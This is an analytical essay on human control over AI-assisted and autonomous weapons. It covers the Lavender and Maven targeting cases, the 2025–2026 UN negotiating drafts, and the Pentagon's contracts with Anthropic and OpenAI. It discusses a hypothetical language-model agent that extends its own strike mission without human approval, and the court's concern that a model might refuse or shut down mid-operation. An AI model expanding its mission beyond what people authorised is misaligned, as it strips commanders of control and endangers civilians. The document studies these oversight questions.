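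The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy ballistic missiles at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, software that mistakes only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile produces four false alarms for every real missile, so a crew that trusts every alarm will be wrong most of the time.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

System D's 20 seconds comes from accounts of Lavender that go back to an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine. The magazine had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). According to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists of suspected militants and did not have to examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male. The magazine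 also reported an error rate of roughly 10 per cent.

The Israeli military disputes this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The Conversation reported that the military also said analysts must conduct "independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably incorrect. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the systems.

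On both accounts, a person approved each target, which would satisfy a clause that requires only approval. If the clause also required "independent examinations," the dispute would at least be relevant to compliance.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, the most important decision was where to set the confidence threshold, which a commander can do once for thousands of people. Suppose the software's confidence ratings are accurate and a commander lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 per cent. Up to a fifth of the people added to the list will be there by mistake. The officers reviewing the names may not know that the threshold has changed, and a duty to approve each attack does not regulate where it is set.

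### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), although lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April, according to KEYT.

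The reports largely agree that outdated intelligence was involved. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed the site as military. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts had noticed the changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database.

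The role of AI in the strike is disputed. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign believed human analysts had missed the school. They thought the compound was probably a target planned long in advance, which people would have reviewed again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also thought the likely cause was a common human error.

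Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, gave a different emphasis in September. By EconoTimes' account, they said that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, a lapse Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, likewise lists reliance on AI as one of several preventable failures.

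The two accounts are compatible. An outdated record can mislead both the software and the person who checks its recommendation against the same record. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg's account doesn't contradict this. If Petraeus is right, the strike met the requirement that a person approve each attack.

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked on the lists, some of them for years. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review the intelligence. More time might not have saved the school, though, if the reviewers had spent it on a file that described a military base. A different source of information could have saved it, since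 Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Central Command has since strengthened its reviews of planned targets and now uses more public information in them, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, but it still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself.

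### Where people add errors or act too late

A person who overrules a machine can also make things worse. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Participants in their experiment rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials in which the AI contradicted them, much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets did hardly any better than the civilians.

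This argument against approval is weaker than it looks. An officer who can only accept or refuse System D's names cannot add a civilian to the list. Refusing a name wrongly leaves a fighter alive, which is a military disadvantage, but a wrong approval can kill someone who should never have been on the list. The Vincennes crew went beyond refusing a recommendation when it attacked an aircraft that the system had identified as civilian. A clause could guard against that by requiring the person's decision to match the software's recommendation before an attack, at least where there is time.

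The case for dropping approval altogether also depends on the software being better than the people. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but accurately recognising a building from the air would not have been enough in Minab, where the question was what people now used the building for. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the AI reduced harm to civilians.

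Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports another objection from Roff, Moyes's co-author on meaningful human control. Roff worries that demands for physical control make older weapons look better just because a person pushes a button, even when those weapons do more harm.

The argument against approval is strongest for System A. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and the ship's gun can hit it at up to 1,500 metres. The crew then has five seconds, less than the cadets had just to recognise an aircraft. If the crew wrongly refuses, or correctly approves a second too late, the navy can lose the ship. A navy that had to approve each shot might train its crew to press the button at every prompt, which would satisfy the clause, but the gun would still determine when it fires.

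System A's crew has more time when deciding whether to switch on the automatic mode and whether to leave it on as other aircraft approach. The Patriot crew might have benefited most from a better picture of the airspace at that stage, before an alarm left them a minute to decide.

### What would make approval more than nominal

For System D, approval could add something if officers had enough time, information that did not come from the software, and real authority to refuse, and if someone measured whether they caught errors. A clause can partly specify each of these four conditions. It would also have to name decision-support systems, because most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude System D.

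Time for review is the easiest condition to put into words. A cap of 12 approvals per officer per hour allows an average of five minutes per name. Unlike a minimum time per name, the cap lets an officer decide obvious cases quickly and spend longer on difficult ones. But an inattentive officer can still approve 12 names in four minutes and do nothing for the rest of the hour.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) suggests an interface that makes users check other sources for nearby civilians before they can approve an attack. After Minab, some targeting experts proposed automated comparisons with public maps, according to The Decoder. A clause could require at least one independent source that the software had not used. Its drafters would have to define "independent" carefully, because two databases may both have copied the same old record.

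A clause could also require officers to record their own assessment before they see the software's, as the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues did not compare this order with the reverse, so although their results suggest the idea, they don't show that it works. The requirement would also slow System D considerably, because officers would have to examine the evidence on each person from scratch.

Authority to refuse is harder to guarantee. Suppose approving a name takes one click, while refusing it requires a five-minute explanation. An officer who refused all 18 wrong names in an hour's work would need 90 minutes to explain the refusals. A clause can require that refusal be as quick as approval, forbid penalties for refusing, and prohibit an attack if nobody answers. It can do little about informal pressure, such as a commander repeatedly asking why the day's list is so short.

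The refusal rate is easy to count but hard to interpret. In the opening example, the officer refused only about 1 per cent of the names because the checking was poor, but a careful officer with excellent software could have the same rate. Requiring a minimum rate would be worse, since officers could meet it by refusing names at random.

Airports have a better way to test luggage screeners. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a fake image of a weapon to a scan and record whether the screener notices. An armed force could similarly mix names it knows to be wrong into System D's list, with a reliable block to keep them from reaching a strike unit. If an officer catches only 2 of 20, most of the real errors are probably getting through too. A clause could suspend use of the software whenever officers catch less than, say, 80 per cent of the test errors.

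Test names contain only the kinds of error that someone thought to include. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Investigating who was hit could reveal errors that the tests missed, but only after the attack.

| Condition | What a clause can state | How a party could comply on paper |
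|---|---|---|
| Time | A maximum number of approvals per officer per hour | Click quickly, then wait |
| Independent information | A check against a source the software did not use | Consult a second database that copies the first |
| Authority to refuse | No penalty, no extra paperwork, and no attack without an answer | Keep the rule and press officers for longer lists |
| Measured refusals | A minimum share of test errors that officers must catch | Insert test errors that nobody could miss |

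System A's crew cannot meet these conditions in the five seconds before the gun fires, but it can meet versions of them when it turns on the automatic mode. The crew may then have several minutes to decide, data from outside the ship on civilian air traffic, and a captain who can refuse permission. The navy can also run drills with simulated airliners and count how often the crew switches the gun off in time.

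## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

System B's munition picks a vehicle and dives without human approval, so there is no approval step for a clause to improve. A clause can still limit which objects the munition may attack after launch, where, for how long and how many times. Drafters can write such limits without first agreeing on what "meaningful" control is. A crew that sends a munition to look for tanks over 10 square kilometres for six minutes has determined more of the outcome in advance than a crew that gives it 50 square kilometres and half an hour, even if neither crew can call it back.

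### Five measures from December 2025

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS lists five measures through which states "should ensure" human judgment and control.

The first is to operate the weapon under "a responsible chain of command and control", in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations. Any army has a chain of command, so the human assessment is the more demanding part. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September 2026, China objected that "responsible" is subjective. The United States wanted a separate measure specifying what people must assess, including the expected deaths of civilians and damage to civilian property. That measure would give System B's crew a more definite task than assessing "legal obligations".

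Under the second measure, those responsible for the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements.

Under the third measure, the system may not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. This matters most for System E, whose language model could extend the plan to the next valley after processing a new report. By September the text allowed a change that a human had "executed or authorized". Belgium pointed out that this could be any human, even an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted to specify someone operating the system. Israel proposed to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, since a system might lawfully update itself within limits that people had set earlier. Under Israel's wording, System E could extend its own mission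 without human approval as long as the extension was lawful, even if nobody had checked its lawfulness beforehand.

The fourth measure is timely deactivation, or an alternative mechanism such as self-destruction. The United States objected to "timely" because IHL sets no abstract time limits on weapons. It suggested neutralising a weapon, "to the extent feasible", once it no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for. Under that wording, a munition searching for tanks could arguably stay active until its fuel runs out.

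The fifth would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". IHL already forbids attacks on civilian objects, so the limit to military objects adds little unless it means something narrower, which is what the Red Cross wanted.

### What a shorter flight changes

To illustrate what limits on time and area can do, suppose System B flies at 100 kilometres per hour and its sensor covers a strip one kilometre wide. In 30 minutes it flies 50 kilometres and searches 50 square kilometres, provided it never searches the same ground twice. Suppose also that the area contains 200 civilian vehicles and that the software has a 0.5 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a target.

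If the munition has a 99.5 per cent chance of avoiding a false match on each vehicle, its chance of avoiding one on all 200 vehicles is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent, which leaves about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match. If the crew limits the flight to six minutes, the munition searches ten square kilometres. If the vehicles are spread evenly, it meets 40 of them, and the chance of at least one false match falls to about 18 per cent.

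| Flight | Area searched | Civilian vehicles | False-match rate | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, farmland | 50 sq km | 200 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 6 minutes, farmland | 10 sq km | 40 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 30 minutes, desert | 50 sq km | 4 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 6 minutes, town | 10 sq km | 400 | 0.5% | 87% |
| 30 minutes, farmland, worse software | 50 sq km | 200 | 2% | 98% |

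The munition may strike a real target before it reaches a civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for one. If there is exactly one real target, at a random point on the 30-minute route, and the software never misses it, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle first is about 37 per cent. If the enemy has already left, the chance is the full 63 per cent.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. Real errors often have a common cause. Suppose the software works perfectly except in a dust haze that occurs on one day in 200, when it takes every vehicle for a target. Its average false-match rate is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one false match on a given flight is also 0.5 per cent, rather than 63 per cent. On the day of the haze, though, 20 munitions launched together would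 all mistake every vehicle for a target. Limiting the number of attacks therefore helps a great deal with errors of this kind, while limiting flight time helps little.

A limit on the number of attacks also matters for System E, which can keep assigning drones for days. If the agent misreads a report and mistakes a depot for a barracks, it may repeat the error with each new assignment. A rule that it must stop after ten attacks until the commander authorises more does not prevent the first error, but it requires someone to review the attacks before the eleventh.

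A limit on time alone is easy to get round. A crew restricted to six minutes per munition can launch five munitions over neighbouring areas. Together they search the same 50 square kilometres, encounter the same 200 vehicles and have the same 63 per cent chance of a false match, but they could hit five vehicles instead of one. Drafters who want to prevent this have to apply the limit to the whole operation rather than to each munition. The cluster-munition convention wrongly applies its ceiling on submunitions to each munition.

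None of these figures comes from the December draft. The ICRC, which supports the draft's measures, acknowledged on 1 September that they set no maximum area or time. In Kaplow's terms the measures are standards rather than rules, even though they mention measurable quantities, because each armed force works out what they require when it applies them. Fuel already limits how long any loitering munition can fly, so a ministry could copy the manufacturer's endurance figure into its instructions, perhaps nine hours for a Harpy NG, and truthfully say that it had limited the duration.

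The limits still have some use even when no values are specified. A commander who takes them seriously has to think about area and time before launch. An investigator can later ask specific questions that a force would struggle to answer if it had set no limits.

### What survived in September 2026

The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 no longer contained the restriction to military objects. On 1 September the chair's new wording also left out the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted the phrase back. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but argued that limiting how many attacks a weapon can make before someone must reauthorise it is a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

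Two days later the chair presented another version. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair had split the measure on the chain of command in two, so that its opening words stood alone. The chair had also replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout the text, considering the older word unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" does not seem much clearer. If System E moves its search area by two kilometres, people can still argue about whether the change is material, as they could about whether it was substantial.

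The heaviest cuts came on the last day. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary of the same reporting for China's Xinhua news agency, describes a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. Human Rights Watch also lists the removal of references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

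| December 2025 measure | By the end of the September session |
|---|---|
| Chain of command, human assessment, ethics | Ethics removed; human review of AI-selected targets reportedly removed too |
| Types of target, duration, area | Not among the reported cuts |
| Number of engagements | Dropped from the chair's text on 1 September; no report that it returned |
| No significant change to mission parameters | Kept, in paragraph 36(d) |
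| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Not among the reported cuts |
| Military objects only | Removed by July 2026 |

Türkiye's closing statement confirms that the measure on mission parameters survived. In the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye cites paragraph 36(d) when it states its reservation about functions that a human has authorised in advance. The evidence that the limits on target type, duration and area also survived is less direct, but their survival would be unsurprising because they were not a new concession. Digital Watch records that the expert group had already named such limits in its 2023 report.

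Removing "reliability" weakens the limits that remain. In the example above, the risk depends on how many civilian vehicles the munition encounters and how often its software mistakes one for a target. Limits on time and area reduce the number of encounters but not the error rate, which a reliability requirement addresses. If the false-match rate is 2 per cent instead of 0.5, even the six-minute flight has a 55 per cent chance of a false match. IHL still obliges an attacker to anticipate a weapon's effects, which is hardly possible without some idea of its error rate, but a state now has to infer the duty to consider reliability, which the earlier text stated explicitly.

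The states that wanted these words removed had a legal argument. The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard terms such as reliability as agreed IHL terms, and the United States said that the text should distinguish clearly between legal principles and other things. Pakistan had already answered this argument in March. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, it said that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether its words already appear in IHL. Pakistan's test seems better for a text meant to add to existing obligations, because a list confined to those obligations would not change what System B's crew is required to do.

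### "Must", "should", "can" and "inter alia"

Even a precise limit forbids nothing if its verb makes it only a recommendation. Negotiators therefore argued about the words introducing the list of measures at least as much as about the measures themselves.

| Opening words | Source | If System B has no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" | Position of Belgium and others, who wanted mandatory measures | A breach |
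| "Should ensure … through, inter alia" | December 2025 draft | No breach: the state has departed from a recommendation |
| "Include inter alia" | Chair's text, 1 September 2026 | Unclear |
| "Can include, where appropriate" | Israel's proposal | No breach, and nothing to explain |

Norway called the chair's formula "quite clever" because it makes the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan preferred a mandatory list but could accept the formula because it at least did not make the measures optional. The formula did not bring views closer on whether all the measures are required. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, Australia could not support wording that required all of them in all circumstances, and the ICRC insisted that all of them are required even if the details vary. Each could have agreed to the formula while interpreting it differently.

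The effect of "inter alia", which means "among other things", depends on the verb before it. After "must", a state has to take the listed measures and perhaps some others. After "should" or "can", a state that sets no time limit can point to some other measure instead, such as better training. Bangladesh had this in mind when it warned that "include inter alia" and "can limit" might turn essential safeguards into options.

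"Can" is also ambiguous between permission, as in "measures can include", and ability, as in a requirement that users "can limit" the weapon's effects. The ICRC noted that the measures on effects and deactivation already used "can" in the second sense, so they required a user to be able to act, but not necessarily to act. It took this as proof that the measures were modest and left no room for further dilution. If a navy must ensure that the crew "can" deactivate System A, it complies by fitting a switch, even if nobody uses the switch as an airliner approaches.

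The United States proposed a further qualifier, "to the extent feasible", but regarded a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm as always necessary. Feasibility would affect only how thoroughly people carried these out, whereas it would also determine whether they had to deactivate a weapon or suspend or redirect an attack at all. The distinction is defensible, because nobody can recall a munition whose link the enemy has jammed. But a buyer who orders a munition without a recall link has made recall infeasible by choice. To prevent that, a clause would have to cover what was feasible when the force bought the weapon as well as when it launched it.

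A paragraph in the December draft provided that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked watering down obligations that states already had. The chair therefore removed the paragraph and left its content to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

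The verb "must" appears elsewhere in the adopted text. Türkiye's examples of paragraphs containing it included the one on legal reviews but not paragraph 36, which holds the measures. The omission is only weak evidence that paragraph 36 does not use "must", because the list was expressly incomplete, but it is consistent with the opposition to mandatory measures earlier in the week.

The same kind of dispute continued in November over what states would do with the text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the review conference's final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

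### Two prohibitions from the Red Cross

The ICRC paper of August 2026 proposes two additions to the text. The first would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" people.

The first phrase comes almost word for word from the landmine treaties. By covering weapons "designed or used" in this way, the ICRC avoids part of the old argument about designers' intent. If a force loads System B with a profile of a walking person, it does not matter that the maker meant the munition for tanks. The second phrase addresses another excuse, that a munition homing in on mobile phones literally attacks an object, even though the phone stands for the person carrying it.

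The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. IHL protects wounded, sick and surrendering fighters as well as civilians, and a soldier gives off the same heat after dropping a rifle as before. The ICRC adds that police forces might acquire the weapons too. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary, which a sensor cannot determine. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain or modify the weapons.

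The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. IHL also allows attacks on objects that are military because of their location, purpose or current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries soldiers and is protected again once it returns to civilian service. The bus's status could change between launch and strike without a sensor detecting it, whereas a tank's status does not change in this way.

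The ICRC cites the December draft as an earlier version of the restriction to "military objectives by nature", but the draft's term, "military objects", is much looser. A bus full of soldiers is also a military objective, but not by nature, so adding "by nature" would make the measure stricter than existing law.

Under the second addition, System B could attack tanks but not pickup trucks with machine guns on the back, which are military by use. This would matter little to an army facing an armoured division, but an army facing insurgents who drive civilian vehicles could no longer use this kind of weapon against most of its targets. A person would have to choose each vehicle, as with System C. System A could fire at missiles, but it could not fire in automatic mode at a fishing boat packed with explosives. Neither addition affects System D, although every name on its list is a person, because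 the ICRC's additions cover only weapons that meet the definition of autonomous weapon systems.

The main objection is that both additions prohibit attacks that IHL permits. A fighter who has not surrendered is a lawful target, and so is the armed pickup. Israel considers existing IHL sufficient for any weapon with autonomous functions. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions and that these weapons could considerably reduce harmful effects. The claim about harm may be right for some systems. For example, a munition that reliably recognises tanks could kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage on the same tanks. But this example supports using autonomous weapons against objects, which the ICRC would allow. To defend their use against people, Russia would need to show that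 a machine can recognise surrender.

Human Rights Watch also wants a prohibition on systems that target people, but it told the meeting on 1 September that such improvements could wait for treaty negotiations. It made this tactical choice to protect the existing text, most of which it wanted to keep.

Both additions are relatively easy to verify. An inspector with access to System B could read the list of target profiles stored in it, which is much easier than finding out how carefully a crew exercised its judgment. An armed force could still load a different list the next day, so the inspector would also need records of what crews loaded before each launch.

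### Why negotiators avoid fixed numbers

A limit of 30 minutes or five attacks would be easier to check than any phrase about judgment, but it would work badly for some weapons. A warship in a strait may face missiles at any moment for days, so its crew would have to restart System A's automatic mode every half hour, probably without much thought. If the gun can fire at only five targets before someone reauthorises it, the sixth missile may hit the ship. Singapore's objection that air defence leaves people only seconds to intervene applies to any limit that requires a human decision during the attack.

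The risk of a false match also depends on terrain. In the table of flights, it is 87 per cent for six minutes over a town and 2 per cent for 30 minutes over desert. A ten-minute limit would forbid the safer flight and allow the more dangerous one. China asked to keep only the limit on types of target, arguing that different battlefields call for different approaches. The United States added that the right precaution is sometimes to move or delay an attack rather than shorten it.

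Published limits can also help the enemy, who could hide for 31 minutes if every munition had to stop after 30. They also become outdated as weapons get faster. A faster version of System B, flying at 200 kilometres per hour, would search 100 square kilometres in the same 30 minutes.

These are good reasons not to set one number for every weapon and place, but they are weaker reasons against setting different numbers for different cases. A treaty could exempt defence against incoming missiles and set limits only for weapons that search for vehicles on land, with stricter limits near towns. It could also cap the expected number of false matches, which is the false-match rate multiplied by the number of civilian vehicles. A cap of 0.05 would allow the desert flight, with 0.02 expected false matches, and forbid the short flight over farmland, with 0.2. Such a cap would reflect the danger much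 better than a limit in minutes. However, the armed force would supply both the false-match rate and the number of civilian vehicles, and outsiders would find it hard to challenge either.

CCW negotiators agreed on numerical limits in 1996, at least for something that engineers can test on a range. Under Amended Protocol II, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The protocol is less strict about anti-vehicle mines scattered in the same way, requiring self-destruction only "to the extent feasible". The United States drew on this provision when it proposed its wording on deactivation.

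States that cannot agree on specific limits could still agree that someone must set them. A clause could require the crew to enter the target type, area, duration and maximum number of attacks before each launch, the weapon to stop when it reaches any of these limits, and the force to keep the record. Directive 3000.09 already does part of this by having reviewers check that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, though 谭 reports that the Pentagon is revising the directive under a presidential memorandum of June 2026. A commander could still enter nine hours and 500 square kilometres, but the entry would have that commander's name on it, and an investigator could ask why the mission needed so much time and area.

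## Clauses that borrow their content from other law: the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

Drafters who cannot agree on a limit can refer to one that already exists elsewhere. A contract could ban any use of System E "that Department policy prohibits", so the parties would not have to agree on limits in minutes or square kilometres. The ban's scope would then depend on the policy, and on whether the parties meant the version in force when they signed or the one in force when the agent assigns its drones. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon broke with one AI company over two explicit prohibitions and signed an agreement with another. That agreement borrows most of its content in this way.

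### Anthropic's two prohibitions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The terms for military work were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

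In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into all the department's contracts for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the ban on autonomous warfare mainly by arguing that current AI models are not reliable enough for it. In a January email to the Pentagon, he attributed the proposed limits to "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and denied second-guessing military expertise. In February, he publicly described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A ban based on this argument could end once the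 models improve.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Part of the dispute was about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared that Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 to call it in real time if they needed an exception to a prohibition. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. A commander facing incoming missiles would understandably not want to make that call. The parties could have avoided the need for it by writing exceptions into the contract, for instance for missile defence. Directive 3000.09 also has exceptions, but the Pentagon's own officials apply them.

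Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage national security systems.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so two courts have reviewed the decision. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the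 Pentagon had deployed it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's built-in restrictions. This can be reconciled with Lin's finding, because a model's training can make it refuse a request even when its maker has no access to it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

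On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's two prohibitions, since Lin also held that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. By September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

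### "All lawful purposes" and "independently direct"

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published the central passage the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The table analyzes the passage part by part.

| Words in the contract | Effect |
|---|---|
| The department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes" | Permits everything that no law forbids |
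| "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Repeats the reference to law and adds standards that the department largely sets itself |
| The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" | States a prohibition |
| "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Confines the prohibition to cases that some other text identifies |
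| It will not assume "other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Protects approvals that other rules already demand |
| Testing "per DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)" | Refers to the directive's requirements on testing |

The first row matters most. US law does not ban autonomous weapons as such, so the department may use the model for them unless a particular use would violate IHL or some other law, and its own lawyers make that judgment first. Anthropic had wanted its bans to apply even to uses the government considered legal. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* draws the same contrast.

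Suppose System E's agent runs on OpenAI's model. The department could argue that the agent does not act "independently" because a commander approved its plan, even if the approval came three days ago and the plan names only a kind of target. If the agent only ranks targets and a simpler program sends the commands, the department could add that the agent does not "direct" anything. It could also deny that the drones are "autonomous weapons", since each one flies to a target that the agent gives it. This last argument is weakest, because the agent and the drones together probably fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

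OpenAI tends to leave out the qualifiers when it describes the contract. Its published red lines rule out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", with no mention of independence or of what policy requires. In September a spokesperson described the same unqualified ban as a restriction in the signed agreement, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reports a third wording, from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On the night of the deal, he said both sides had put the principle of "human responsibility for the use of force" into the agreement. This is a weaker commitment than "human control", because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having controlled it.

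### Does any policy require "human control"?

The prohibition applies only where some other text "requires human control". The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites in the next sentence, but the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no policy requires human control of conventional weapons, so the prohibition never applies.

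The US government treats the two terms as different in meaning. According to the Lieber Institute, it rejected the term "human control" at a session in Geneva from 2 to 6 March, days after the contract. The department's lawyers could cite that refusal as evidence that the terms mean different things.

A court would probably still reject the argument and read "human control" as shorthand for what the directive requires. American judges generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect, and a prohibition that can never apply has none. Informed readers also use the term loosely. The Lieber Institute analysis itself describes the OpenAI agreement as referring to existing policy requirements for human control, which makes sense only if "control" is shorthand in this way.

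OpenAI would gain little from winning. The directive regulates how developers design and test weapons and how officials approve them, but it does not list cases in which a person must control a strike. If System E lets its commander set the kind of target, the area and the duration, and senior officials approve the system, the department could let the model direct the drones without violating the directive or the contract. On this reading, the contract forbids only what the department's policy already forbids. However, a violation of that policy would also be a breach of contract, which would give a company outside the Pentagon grounds to object.

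The condition fits nuclear weapons better, because the 2022 American promise about decisions to use them does contain the word "control". But the parties probably didn't write a sentence about autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear launches in mind.

The sentence on "other high-stakes decisions" is just as easy to satisfy. If OpenAI's model produced System D's list, it would propose names and an officer would approve them. The model would not have assumed the officer's decision, even if the officer spent only 20 seconds on each name.

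### Static and dynamic references

A reference to another text is static if it means the version in force on a particular date, and dynamic if it follows later changes. The Pentagon is reportedly revising its directive. If it deleted the requirement of human judgment, a contract with a static reference to the current version would still forbid OpenAI's model from directing a weapon that fails that requirement. Under a dynamic reference, the prohibition would end without anyone amending the contract.

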